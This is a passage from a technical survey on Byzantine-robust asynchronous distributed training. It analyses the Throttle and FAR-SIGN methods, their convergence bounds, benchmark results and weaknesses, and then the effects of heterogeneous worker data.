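Dahan and Levy assume a limit on Byzantine updates. A server can instead limit each worker's influence by taking a smaller step with each additional report from that worker. Otsuka and colleagues published a method that does this, Throttle, in September 2026. In their tests, Throttle kept high accuracy under floods that made up 94% of all updates. But its theorem guarantees nothing useful at the settings they tested, and a single silent worker can stop training.

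### Shrinking weights and restarts

Throttle divides training into rounds, and all workers start a round from the same model.

1. A worker's first update in the round gets the step size η/n, its second η/q, its third η/q² and so on, where q > 1 is fixed.
2. The server applies every update on arrival and sends the new model back to that worker.
3. Once every worker has reported at least once, the server sends the current model to all of them, discards any gradients still in progress and resets the counts.

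However many updates a worker sends, its weights in one round add up to at most

1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + … = 1/n + 1/(q−1)

With 25 workers and q = 1.5, this is 2.04. A worker's second update has a weight of 0.67, far more than the 0.04 of its first. This is because the workers' first updates all use the same model and together count as one synchronous step of weight 1, while each later update is more like a step of plain asynchronous SGD.

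In the earlier flooding example, the loss is x²/2, nine honest workers each need one second per gradient, and one Byzantine worker sends the value −1 ninety times per second. In each one-second round, the honest workers lower x by 0.9ηx and the Byzantine worker raises it by at most (1/10 + 1/(q−1))·η. The table shows where the model settles. The last column gives the number of effective steps (the total weight of all updates) in 100 seconds for a different case, in which all ten workers are honest but one needs 100 seconds per gradient.

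| q | Largest weight of one worker per round | Resting point under the flood | Effective steps with one slow worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous SGD | no limit | 10 | 901 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| Infinite (synchronous) | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |

If the Byzantine worker sent 900 updates per second, the plain server's resting point would move to 100, while Throttle's would not change. But at 90 updates per second, q = 1.1 is slightly worse than no defence, because each honest worker reports only once per round and gets a weight of 0.1. A larger q gives better protection but wastes more of the fast workers' gradients. With q = 1.5, a fast worker has used 97% of the weight available for repeats after ten seconds, and its gradients barely count for the remaining 90 seconds.

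### An aggregator that takes one vector at a time

The first updates of a round would suit a median, since they all use the same model. But they arrive one by one, and waiting for all of them would make the server synchronous. Throttle therefore needs a rule that processes each vector alone, with outputs that add up to a robust aggregate. Otsuka and colleagues call such a rule local:

Agg(g₁, …, gₙ) = (1/n)·Σ A(gᵢ; S)

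S is information that the server fixes before the round begins. In centred clipping, S consists of the anchor a and the radius r. Centred clipping is local because it shortens each vector's difference from the anchor separately. The median is not local, because the effect of one vector depends on all the others.

In the earlier example with five workers, a = 1.0 and r = 0.5, so the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 pass unchanged and −29.4 becomes 0.5. The server can apply a fifth of each clipped value as it arrives. These steps add up to 0.98, the same result as clipping and averaging all five at once. Throttle uses the previous round's aggregate as its anchor, shortening it to the gradient limit G if it is longer.

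No local rule can be robust without S. Suppose n−1 honest workers all send the same vector u and one Byzantine worker sends v. Because the honest vectors are identical, a robust aggregator must return exactly u, whatever v is. The case v = u gives A(u) = u for every u. The rule is then the plain mean, which the Byzantine worker can move anywhere by choosing v.

Otsuka and colleagues propose a second local rule, the centred truncated mean, which replaces any vector too far from the anchor with the anchor itself. They prove that the rule is robust if the anchor is close enough to the honest gradients.

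The theorem assumes a robust local rule, but its example, centred clipping, does not fully meet that assumption. The clipping radius is 2G, large enough to leave every honest gradient unchanged, but Byzantine workers can then shift the aggregate by up to 4δG even when the honest gradients are identical. A smaller radius requires a good anchor, and the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues covers a Byzantine share of at most 10%.

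### The two limits of q

As q goes to infinity, repeated reports have no weight, and Throttle becomes synchronous SGD with a robust aggregator. Its bound is then the usual synchronous one, with an error floor of order cδσ².

When q is close to 1 and every worker is honest, repeats have almost full weight. The bound then matches the one Mishchenko and colleagues proved for honest asynchronous workers, except that its last term is LΔ/T instead of nLΔ/T.

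Otsuka and colleagues derive this from the claim that the number of effective steps approaches T, the number of updates. But by their formula, it approaches T − (n−1)R, where R is the number of rounds, so the match also requires long rounds. With one slow worker among ten, a round has 901 updates and up to 892 effective steps. If all ten workers are equally fast, each round consists of ten first updates with a total weight of 1, so Throttle takes one effective step per ten gradients, whatever q is.

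### What the theorem guarantees

Besides the usual assumptions on smoothness and noise, the theorem requires that no sampled honest gradient is longer than G. The server clips repeated updates to length G. Let T_eff be the number of effective steps, h the number of honest workers and θ = R/T_eff the restart ratio. The ratio is close to 1 when few workers report more than once per round and falls when many do. With a suitable step size, the expected squared gradient norm is at most of order

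√((LΔσ²/T_eff)·(1 − θ + θ/h)) + (LΔ/T_eff)^(2/3)·((1−θ)·(n²G² + Q))^(1/3) + LΔ/T_eff + θQ

where

Q = cδσ² + G²f²/(q−1)²

The first three terms vanish as T_eff grows, leaving an error floor of θQ. The bound holds without a limit on delays or on the Byzantine share of updates, unlike the theorems for BASGD and μ²-SGD.

T_eff also includes the weight of Byzantine updates. Suppose q = 1.5, each honest worker reports once per round, and five Byzantine workers flood the server. Each round then adds 11 effective steps, ten of which come from repeated Byzantine updates. The best step size depends on T_eff and θ, which are known only after the run.

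### Removing asynchrony, then the Byzantine updates

The proof builds on the virtual sequence for honest asynchronous SGD and compares three sequences.

- x is the sequence of real models.
- y applies each update when its computation starts, with the weight it will get on arrival. Updates that the next restart will discard get a weight of zero.
- z is like y, but with an honest gradient in place of every Byzantine update.

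Going from x to y removes asynchrony. The two sequences differ by at most n−1 in-flight updates, each with norm at most 3G, so they are at most 3(n−1)ηG apart. They coincide at every restart, because no updates are in flight then.

The step from y to z removes the Byzantine updates. Replacing a repeated Byzantine update changes that update by at most 2G, and the weights of one worker's repeats sum to at most 1/(q−1). The repeats of f Byzantine workers can therefore separate y from z by at most 2Gfη/(q−1) within a round. The aggregator's error on the first updates adds a distance of order η·√(cδ)·σ.

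The sequence z moves almost like ordinary SGD. Between restarts, the two distances do little harm when η is small. At a restart, however, z has to jump back to the real model. A jump of length s can raise the loss by about s·‖∇f‖, which is at most

(η/2)·‖∇f‖² + s²/(2η)

The progress that z makes can offset the first part. Since s is proportional to η, the second part is of order ηQ per round. Progress over the whole run is proportional to η·T_eff, so R restarts leave an error of order θQ however small η is.

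### How large is the error floor?

The main part of the floor is θG²f²/(q−1)². Otsuka and colleagues note that it remains even if honest gradients have no noise, so momentum alone cannot remove it.

The theorem assumes that no gradient is longer than G, so the squared gradient norm is at most G² even without training. The floor is therefore informative only if it is below G². For n = 25 and f = 5, the floor is 25θG²/(q−1)², leaving out constants. The proof's constant for this term is 34.

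| Who reports repeatedly in each round | Restart ratio θ | Smallest useful q, constants dropped | Smallest useful q with the constant 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the last worker to report | (q−1)/(q+23) | 2 | 20.5 |
| Only the five Byzantine workers | (q−1)/(q+4) | 4.1 | 27.8 |
| Nobody | 1 | 6 | 30.2 |

The first row is the most favourable case for the bound and the last is the least favourable, although Byzantine workers that never repeat could not do the damage this term allows for.

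The experiments used q = 1.1 and q = 1.5. Even in the most favourable case and without the constant, the floor is about 10G² for q = 1.1 and 2G² for q = 1.5, so the theorem doesn't explain why these settings worked.

A loose proof is only part of the reason. Suppose every honest worker reports once per round, while the Byzantine workers flood the server with vectors of length G that point the wrong way. The honest gradients can outweigh these vectors only if

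(n−f)/n > f·(1/n + 1/(q−1))

For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, this requires q > 9.3. Below that value, the attackers can move the model in a direction that increases the loss, for any honest gradient length up to G.

### The benchmark under flooding

Otsuka and colleagues compared Throttle with Kardam, BASGD, BASGDm and μ²-SGD on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in the earlier tests. They report 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, in the main text, but 20 workers, 15 of them honest, in the detailed configuration. The stated run length of 800 rounds of 20 updates is also consistent with 20 workers. Each method used the step size that gave it the best accuracy without an attack. Throttle's accuracy without an attack was 99.2% with q = 1.1 and 99.1% with q = 1.5.

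The floods had four rates, at which 33%, 60%, 83% or 94% of all updates were Byzantine. Throttle kept higher accuracy overall than the other methods. It did better than BASGDm when the flood repeated one fixed vector, and better than μ²-SGD with the weighted geometric median under both kinds of flood. μ²-SGD assumes that Byzantine updates are a minority, but they were the majority at three of the four rates.

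The weights show why such a small q was enough here. The honest workers' speeds were in the ratio 1 : 2 : … : 15, so they send 120 updates in total in the time the slowest takes to send one. At the highest flood rate, the Byzantine workers send about 1,800 in that time, which is 94% of all updates. With q = 1.5, the honest updates have a total weight of about 25 and the Byzantine ones about 10, or 29% of the weight. With q = 1.1, the Byzantine updates have 43% of the weight.

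The unequal speeds of the honest workers therefore helped Throttle, because fast honest workers also used up most of their allowance. If all 15 had been equally fast, reporting once per round, their total weight would have been 0.75, and the Byzantine share would have been 93% for q = 1.5. The benchmark includes neither this case nor a comparison with plain asynchronous SGD plus clipping. Throttle clipped repeated updates to length 1, which alone reduced each flood vector to a tenth of its length.

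BASGD and BASGDm used 11 buffers, and five Byzantine workers can corrupt five of them. The trimmed mean then drops five values at each end and keeps only the median. If all five bad values lie on the same side, the median is the honest value closest to them. This is a likely reason a fixed vector hurt BASGDm, whose buffers are otherwise well suited to floods of reports.

### Failure under the Empire attack

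In the tests with the four standard attacks, every third update was Byzantine. Throttle did well except under "Fall of Empires", in which each Byzantine worker sends −6 times the mean of the latest honest gradients. Under that attack, Throttle reached only 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for μ²-SGD with the weighted geometric median.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) designed this attack in *Fall of Empires* to show that keeping the aggregate close to the true gradient is not enough, because the loss falls only if the two have a positive inner product. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is close to the honest mean but has the wrong sign. Near a stationary point, the true gradient is small, so even a small error can reverse the aggregate's direction.

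Throttle's settings left it open to this attack. The clipping radius for first updates was 100, which was probably too large to have much effect. Without effective clipping, fifteen honest gradients and five vectors of −6 times their mean average to (15 − 30)/20 = −0.75 times the honest mean, so the step goes uphill.

Repeats had a clipping limit of 1. Clipping can weaken honest workers' updates more than the attackers', because an honest gradient computed on 16 images is mostly noise, while much of the noise cancels in the mean that the attackers send. Suppose that, after clipping, an honest gradient has a component of 0.3 along the true gradient and a Byzantine vector has a component of −0.9. Two honest updates and one Byzantine update then sum to −0.3 in that direction. Under sign flipping, the Byzantine vector is as noisy as an honest gradient and contributes only −0.3, so the sum is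 +0.3 and training continues.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that both of the better methods used momentum. They expect momentum and a tuned clipping radius to narrow the gap but have not tested this.

### Faster than asynchronous SGD without an attack?

The least-squares test in which μ²-SGD converged slowly also included Throttle. The problem had 400 parameters, and the 40 honest workers were processes sharing 20 processor cores, so the delays were not simulated. Each method was limited to 32,000 gradients, counting those that Throttle discarded at restarts. All methods used averaging instead of robust aggregation, and Throttle ran without clipping.

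| Method | Tuned step size | Final excess loss (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| μ²-SGD | 0.125 | 18,200 |
| BASGD, 10 buffers | 5.04 | 8,890 |
| BASGDm, 10 buffers | 5.04 | 6,990 |
| Synchronous SGD | 0.198 | 3,460 |
| Asynchronous SGD | 0.5 | 137 |
| Throttle, q = 1.1 | 1.59 | 7.1 |
| Throttle, q = 1.5 | 3.17 | 2.6 |

Throttle's excess loss was 19 to 54 times smaller than that of plain asynchronous SGD. Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to the larger step sizes that throttling allows. Shrinking weights also resemble a schedule of decreasing step sizes, which usually reduces the noise in the final model. Plain asynchronous SGD used a constant step size in this test, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

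According to the main text, q = 1.1 gave the lowest final error, but in the results table q = 1.5 did. For q = 1.1, the standard deviation over three runs was as large as the mean, so the ranking is uncertain.

In another version of the test, one worker slept for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. This had little effect on Throttle, but the worker's share of the updates fell only from 2.5% to 1.7%, so it still reported about two-thirds as often as the others. If it had really been 100 times slower, 32,000 gradients would have covered only about eight rounds, or about 650 effective steps with q = 1.5.

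### Silence as an attack

A Byzantine worker that never reports keeps a round open while the weights shrink. With 25 workers, the other 24 can then contribute a total weight of at most 49 for q = 1.5, or 241 for q = 1.1, no matter how many gradients they send. A worker that reports once an hour is almost as harmful, since it limits training to about 49 effective steps per hour for q = 1.5. Neither the paper nor its appendix discusses this attack.

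The timer in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* handles silent workers, and Throttle has nothing similar. The server could end a round after n−f workers have reported. But up to f of those could be Byzantine, so an honest majority among them would require n > 3f, and the slowest honest workers might never contribute.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a network without a server, where workers exchange models directly. If each worker chooses which workers to ask for a model, Byzantine workers cannot flood that worker, but they can delay their answers. The paper calls a solution for asynchronous workers "not straightforward" and leaves it to future research.

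A Byzantine worker that reports last also decides when the restart happens. Otsuka and colleagues allow Byzantine workers to see all honest computations, so such a worker could restart the round just before a useful gradient arrives. This would bias the surviving gradients, which the proof requires to be unbiased.

### Identities and bounded gradients

With Throttle, unlike the method of Xie and colleagues, the server has to know who sent each update. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops a machine from inventing new names during training. But Throttle can't end a round until every registered name has reported, so an attacker can block training by registering a single name and never using it. Names that the attacker does use add to f, and the main part of the floor grows with f² if q and θ stay the same.

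In practice the server does not know the gradient limit G, and setting it high enough to cover every sample would raise the floor, which is proportional to G². The digit experiments instead clipped gradients at a limit of 1, which usually shortens honest gradients too. Otsuka and colleagues leave the analysis of this case to future work, so the theorem does not cover the version of Throttle that withstood the floods.

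## Can the server use only the signs of the reports?

If the server uses only the signs of the reports, a Byzantine worker gains nothing by sending very large numbers. Paul and colleagues published a method based on this idea, FAR-SIGN, in May 2026. Whenever a report arrives, the server moves the model a fixed distance in a direction given by the sign of a running average. It needs no trusted data and never waits for other workers. Paul and colleagues proved that the model approaches the set of stationary points with probability one, even if the loss is not convex. However, their main analysis excludes flooding, and their bound on convergence speed is too weak to be informative even for a small neural network.

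### One report, one fixed step

Each worker has a fixed list of m directions, which the server knows, and reports slopes along them. The slope along a direction a is the rate at which the loss rises along a, given by the inner product ⟨a,g⟩ of a with the worker's gradient g. In the simplest version, the directions are the d coordinate axes, so each slope is one coordinate of the gradient.

The server stores a running average y for every worker and direction, starting at zero. When a worker reports the slope Y along a, the server

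1. moves the model from x to x − η·sign(y)·a, where sign(y) is 1, 0 or −1;
2. sends the new model to that worker;
3. replaces y with (1−γ)·y + γ·Y.

The server uses the average from before the report arrived, so each report affects only later steps. A Byzantine worker can choose the signs of its own averages, but it can't move the model further by reporting a larger slope.

Signs also help near a minimum. In the earlier flooding example, the server received nine honest updates and k Byzantine ones per second. Clipping left the model at k/9 instead of at the minimum, 0, because honest gradients shrink near the minimum and Byzantine ones do not. With signs, every honest report moves the model by the full η, however close the model is to the minimum. If the averages are accurate, the model returns to 0 for any k below 9.

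### Why the sign of an average?

The sign of a single noisy report can be misleading. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example with the loss x/4, whose true slope is always 1/4. A reported slope is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The mean report is 1/4, as it should be, but the mean sign is −1/2. A server that follows the sign of each report therefore moves uphill on average. The sign of an average is more reliable:

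| Reports averaged | Correct sign | Average exactly zero | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| 100 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Earlier sign-based methods often avoided this problem by assuming symmetric noise with a single peak. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), synchronous workers vote on the sign of each coordinate. If a share δ of the n workers reverse their signs, the vote on a coordinate is wrong with probability at most 1/((1−2δ)·√n·S), where S is the size of the slope divided by the standard deviation of its noise. For 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and S = 1, the bound is 26%. FAR-SIGN needs only noise with mean zero and bounded variance. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) also requires only bounded noise variance,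 but its setting has no Byzantine workers.

Error feedback, the remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues, stores the part of the gradient that the sign leaves out and adds it to the next gradient, so over time the server applies the whole gradient. With Byzantine workers this would be a weakness, because the server would eventually apply their vectors at full magnitude too.

Averaging each worker's reports is useful even if the noise is symmetric. Suppose 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and always push in the wrong direction. If each honest worker's average has the correct sign with probability p, the 39 honest workers have a net push of 39·(2p−1). This exceeds the Byzantine push of 12 only if p is above 65%. With Gaussian noise, a single report reaches that probability only if the slope is at least 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. For an average of 100 reports, 0.04 times is enough.

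### Two step sizes

The running average covers roughly the last 1/γ reports. A smaller γ removes more noise but makes the average slower to change when the model moves.

Suppose one honest worker reports on the loss x²/2 and the model is moving down towards 0 by η per report. The slope changes sign when the model passes 0, but the average changes sign about 1/γ reports later, when the model has overshot by about η/γ. With η = 0.01, the overshoot is about 1 if γ = 0.01 and about 0.1 if γ = 0.1.

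The noise disappears only if γ shrinks to zero, and removing the overshoot also requires η/γ to shrink to zero, so the model's step size η has to fall faster than γ. This is called two-timescale averaging. For gradient reports, Paul and colleagues make η proportional to t^(−3/4−ε) and γ proportional to t^(−1/2), where ε is a small positive number. Leaving out constants and ε, η/γ is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 after 10,000 reports and 0.01 after 100 million.

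### When do honest directions outweigh Byzantine ones?

Convergence requires that, for every non-zero vector v and every set of f workers, the sum of |⟨a,v⟩| over those workers' directions a is smaller than the sum over the other workers' directions.

To see why, let v be the true gradient. Once the averages are accurate, an honest report along a lowers the loss by about η·|⟨a,v⟩|, while a Byzantine report raises it by at most about the same amount. The condition ensures that the honest reports outweigh the Byzantine ones whatever the direction of the gradient.

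If every worker reports on all d coordinates, each worker contributes the same sum, and the condition is an honest majority, f < n/2. The server must then store n·d averages, as many numbers as in the method of Dahan and Levy.

At the other extreme, each worker reports along a single direction. For a model with two parameters and four workers, one of them Byzantine, the directions (2,0), (0,2), (1,2) and (−2,1) satisfy the condition. For v = (1,0), the slopes have sizes 2, 0, 1 and 2, so no worker's slope is larger than the other three combined. If two workers had the direction (1,0) and the other two had (0,1), only two workers would measure v = (1,0), and if one of them were Byzantine, it could cancel the honest one's report.

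This set of directions comes from *Online Learning with Adversaries*, where Ganesh, Reiffers-Masson and Thoppe (2023) used signs and two step sizes to estimate the mean of a random vector. They proved that their method converges if and only if the condition holds. In a simulation where all five workers measured the same number, the estimate converged with two Byzantine workers and diverged with three.

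With one direction per worker, the server stores only n averages, but it needs very many workers. For any d−1 of the directions, there is a nonzero vector v perpendicular to all of them. At least 2f+1 other workers must measure v, so n must be at least d+2f. A network with d = 79,510 parameters and f = 12 Byzantine workers would need at least 79,534 workers.

### Why the model converges

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, has continuous second derivatives and grows without limit far from the origin. Ordinary classifiers do not meet the last condition, because adding the same number to every output bias leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. A penalty on large weights would fix this.

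The argument has four steps.

1. **The averages become accurate.** Let e be the difference between an honest worker's averages and the true slopes at the current model. Because η/γ goes to zero, the model hardly moves while the averages adapt, and e goes to zero with probability one. The sum of η·‖e‖ over all steps is also finite.

2. **The loss falls on average.** The condition on the directions gives

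   E f(x(t+1)) ≤ f(x(t)) − η·c·‖∇f(x(t))‖₁ + 2η·Σ‖e‖₁ + constant·η²

   where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, c > 0 measures how far the honest directions outweigh the Byzantine ones, and Σ runs over the honest workers.

3. **The model stays bounded.** The last two terms have finite sums over the whole run. A theorem by Robbins and Siegmund then shows that the loss converges, so the model cannot drift off to infinity. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the gradient must also come arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

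4. **The model cannot keep leaving.** In the long run, the model's path follows a differential inclusion, a differential equation that allows a set of velocities at each point. The set covers every choice the Byzantine workers could make. The loss falls along every path except where the gradient is zero, so the model approaches the set of stationary points.

Ganesh and colleagues had already used a differential inclusion in this way for mean estimation. In their proof, they track the distance to the true mean instead of the loss.

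### Rates for gradients and for loss values

For gradient reports, the average of E‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the first t steps, weighted by step size, is at most

C·m^(3/2)·n·t^(−1/4+ε)

for some constant C. The exponent nearly matches the best rate known for noisy gradients without Byzantine workers. It comes from three sources of error. Noise in the averages is of order √γ, or t^(−1/4). The lag is of order η/γ, or t^(−1/4−ε). The starting loss contributes a term of order t^(−1/4+ε), because the step sizes add up to only about t^(1/4−ε).

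A worker can also estimate slopes without computing gradients. It evaluates the loss at two nearby models and reports

(f(x+λa) − f(x−λa)) / (2λ)

Estimating the slope from loss values is useful when computing gradients takes too much memory or the model is a black box. But if each loss value has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the estimated slope has noise with standard deviation 0.7 for λ = 0.1 and 7 for λ = 0.01. A larger λ reduces the noise but approximates the slope less accurately. The proof balances these two errors best with λ proportional to t^(−1/6), and the bound then falls as t^(−1/6+ε).

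If both loss values contain exactly the same noise, the noise cancels and the rate improves to nearly t^(−1/2). Using the same batch of data for both values is not enough, because the worker then measures the slope of the batch's loss, which differs from the true slope just as an ordinary sampled gradient does.

The step sizes in these rate theorems do not meet the conditions for almost-sure convergence. For gradient reports, γ² is of order 1/t, so its sum is infinite, but making γ shrink slightly faster makes the sum finite and barely worsens the rate. For loss values with independent noise, step sizes that meet both sets of conditions give a rate exponent of nearly −1/8 at best, according to the formulas in the proof.

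In *Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) proved that the excess loss in mean estimation falls as 1/√t, the best possible order for that kind of loss. Byzantine workers multiply the part of the bound that comes from the starting distance by a factor. If all n workers measure the same number and f of them are Byzantine, this factor is n/(n−2f), or about 1.9 for 12 Byzantine workers out of 51.

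### The bound for a small network

The network in the FAR-SIGN experiments has m = 79,510 parameters, and n = 51 workers report on all of its coordinates, so m^(3/2)·n is about 1.1 billion. With C = 1 and ε ignored, the bound falls below 1 only after about 2×10³⁶ steps if workers report gradients and 2×10⁵⁴ if they report loss values.

This is partly because the norm adds up the absolute values of 79,510 coordinates. If the gradient is spread evenly over them, its Euclidean length is 282 times smaller than that norm. The factor is then about 4 million, which still requires about 3×10²⁶ steps.

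The factor is so large because the analysis allows only one slope per step. The server has 51 × 79,510 (about 4.1 million) averages, so each receives a new slope only once in 4.1 million steps, and the model can move a long way in between. A worker that sent its whole gradient would update 79,510 averages at once. Paul and colleagues say their results extend to such cases with different constants, but do not give the constants.

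### Floods, slow workers and long delays

The main analysis rules out flooding by assuming that every worker is equally likely to report next. Using only the signs of the reports would not prevent flooding. If the Byzantine worker in the flooding example sends more than nine reports per second, the model rises without limit, just as it does with clipping.

An honest majority of workers is not enough when the honest workers are slow, even if the Byzantine workers are not unusually fast. Suppose 12 Byzantine workers report once per second and 39 honest workers report once every four seconds. The Byzantine workers then account for 12 steps per second, and the honest workers for fewer than 10.

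Silent workers do little harm because the server never waits for anyone, although the analysis formally excludes them too.

The theorem also requires a random variable τ that is at least as large as every delay and whose square has a finite mean. Read literally, this contradicts the assumption about who reports next. If 51 workers are equally likely to report at each step, a worker waits 51 steps on average between reports, but in an endless run some waits will exceed any fixed number. The proof needs only a limit on how often long delays occur, which these waits satisfy, so the conflict is easy to repair. Delays with a finite mean can still violate that limit if extreme ones are too common.

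### Is FAR-SIGN the first method of its kind?

Like FAR-SIGN, Kardam applies one gradient at a time and resists Byzantine workers without reference data or buffers. Paul and colleagues are therefore not literally correct when they describe FAR-SIGN as the first fully asynchronous method to do so. However, Kardam is not guaranteed to reach a stationary point, as both Paul and colleagues and Roy and colleagues point out.

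Like FAR-SIGN, the method of Dahan and Levy needs neither trusted data nor buffers, but its guarantee covers only convex losses. FAR-SIGN's advance is that it converges almost surely to stationary points for non-convex losses. Unlike Kardam, FAR-SIGN has no filter to limit how often a worker contributes.

### Experiments with handwritten digits

Paul and colleagues tested the version that uses only loss values on MNIST. In the attacks, 12 of the 51 workers were Byzantine. The baseline was CYBER-0, a robust method that also learns from loss values, combined with 25 buffers and six aggregators. The table shows the time to reach 85% accuracy and the highest accuracy. Each baseline figure is the best result among the six aggregators.

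| Attack | FAR-SIGN, seconds | Fastest baseline, seconds | FAR-SIGN, highest accuracy | Baselines, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 417 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Random (Gaussian) values | 35 | 446 | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Constant values | 51 | 480 | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 70 | 604 | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Sign flipping | 120 | 566 | 86.9% | 86.0% |

FAR-SIGN was 17 times faster than the best baseline when there was no attack and 4.7 times faster under sign flipping. Sign flipping is a natural attack on this method because it tends to push every coordinate in the wrong direction, whereas random values largely cancel out. The trimmed mean failed, with an accuracy of about 10% under random values and about 8% under constant values. It probably dropped too few values, since dropping 12 of 25 at each end would have left only the median, which reached 87% and 84% under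 the same attacks.

The experiments do not show how FAR-SIGN performs under asynchrony. At each iteration, the simulation picked a worker at random, and that worker used the current model. The simulation included no delays, stale reports, slow workers or floods of reports.

Most of FAR-SIGN's speed advantage must come from doing less work per loss evaluation, because its accuracy was only comparable or somewhat better for the same number of evaluations. FAR-SIGN changed only 64 coordinates per report, while the baselines rebuilt gradients with all 79,510 coordinates before aggregating them. The baselines also needed about 95 random arrivals to fill all 25 buffers for one step.

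CYBER-0 was designed to avoid rebuilding the gradients before aggregating, which Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025) call "naive" in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. All workers use the same random directions in each round, so the server can aggregate a few numbers per worker. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much faster FAR-SIGN is than CYBER-0 in its original, synchronous form.

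The experiments also provide little evidence about averaging. Each run used 1.28 million loss evaluations, so the server received at most 1.28 million slopes for its 4.1 million averages. If it kept a separate average for each worker and coordinate, as the algorithm requires, at least 86% of the slopes were the first to enter their average. The server updated the average before taking its sign, so most steps used the sign of a single report.

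Paul and colleagues did not test gradient reports or compare FAR-SIGN with Kardam. In tests by Otsuka and colleagues, most gradient-based methods reached about 99% accuracy on the same digits when there was no attack.

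## What changes when workers hold different data?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. This is rarely true in federated learning, because people type different things on their phones. Each honest worker i then has its own loss f_i, and the usual goal is to minimise f, the average of these losses, with every honest worker counting equally. Asynchronous training undermines this equal weighting by giving fast workers more influence, and robust aggregation does so by limiting the influence of unusual gradients. Both effects reduce the influence of an honest worker that is slow and has unusual data.

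### Speed bias

Suppose ten honest workers form two groups of five. The first group has the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the second has (x−1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. The average loss is lowest at x = 0.5. If the first group reports nine times as often, asynchronous SGD takes nine steps with the gradient x for every step with the gradient x−1. With small steps, it settles where 9x + (x−1) = 0, at x = 0.1.

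| Rule | Resting point |
|---|---|
| Every worker counts equally | 0.5 |
| Asynchronous SGD | 0.1 |
| Asynchronous SGD, each step divided by the delay | 0.01 |
| Median weighted by the number of updates | 0 |

Dividing by the delay makes the bias worse because the slow group's delays are nine times as long. The fast group then has 81 times as much influence instead of nine. *Optimization Trade-offs in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods whose step size depends on the delay. According to *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026), the guarantee of Mishchenko and colleagues for arbitrary delays leaves an error of order ζ² when the data differ. Here ζ² is a limit on how far the honest workers' true gradients spread around their average:

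(1/h)·Σ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

where h is the number of honest workers. In the example, ζ² = 0.25, and at x = 0.1 the squared gradient of the average loss is 0.16.

A robust rule weighted by updates does even worse. The slow group contains half of the workers but sends only 10% of the updates, so the weighted median is always the fast group's gradient. A trimming rule designed for 10% Byzantine updates would discard exactly the slow group's updates.

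If all workers are honest, the server can remove the bias toward fast workers' data by choosing at random which worker gets the next task and letting tasks queue at the slow workers. But if the number of tasks in circulation is fixed, a Byzantine worker that never reports eventually holds all of them, and training stalls. Ringleader, which keeps a table with a gradient from every worker, also stalls if one worker never reports. The server could take larger steps for workers that report rarely, but a Byzantine worker could then report rarely on purpose to get larger steps.

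### One vote per worker

Taking the median of one gradient per worker removes the speed bias, but it lets a single Byzantine worker choose which group the model serves. Suppose one Byzantine worker joins the ten honest ones, and all the honest gradients are fresh. The median is then the sixth of 11 values. If the Byzantine worker sends a very large value, the median is x and the model moves to 0. If it sends a very negative value, the median is x−1 and the model moves to 1. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end limits the damage, because the same worker can only move the model to 0.44 or 0.56.

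Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that several robust rules fail on unequal data even without an attack. They trained on handwritten digits with 20 honest workers, each holding different digits, and made some digits much rarer than others. They also designed the mimic attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the same honest worker, and tested it with five Byzantine workers out of 25. The server cannot filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest worker's vectors.

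One remedy, bucketing, puts the workers' vectors into random groups, usually of two, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. The averages differ less than the original vectors, but with groups of two the share of bad inputs can double. The table gives test accuracy when workers hold different data.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
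| Plain mean | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

Bucketing needs a vector from every worker before each step. An asynchronous server could use stored vectors, but these would differ because of their age as well as the workers' data.

### An error floor that no method can avoid

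Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that when workers hold different data, no method can guarantee an error below order δζ², where δ is the share of Byzantine workers. The proof compares two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart.

1. All ten workers are honest. Nine have the loss x²/2 and the tenth has (x−1)²/2, so the best model is 0.1.
2. The tenth worker is Byzantine and behaves exactly as if its loss were (x−1)²/2. The honest workers' best model is 0.

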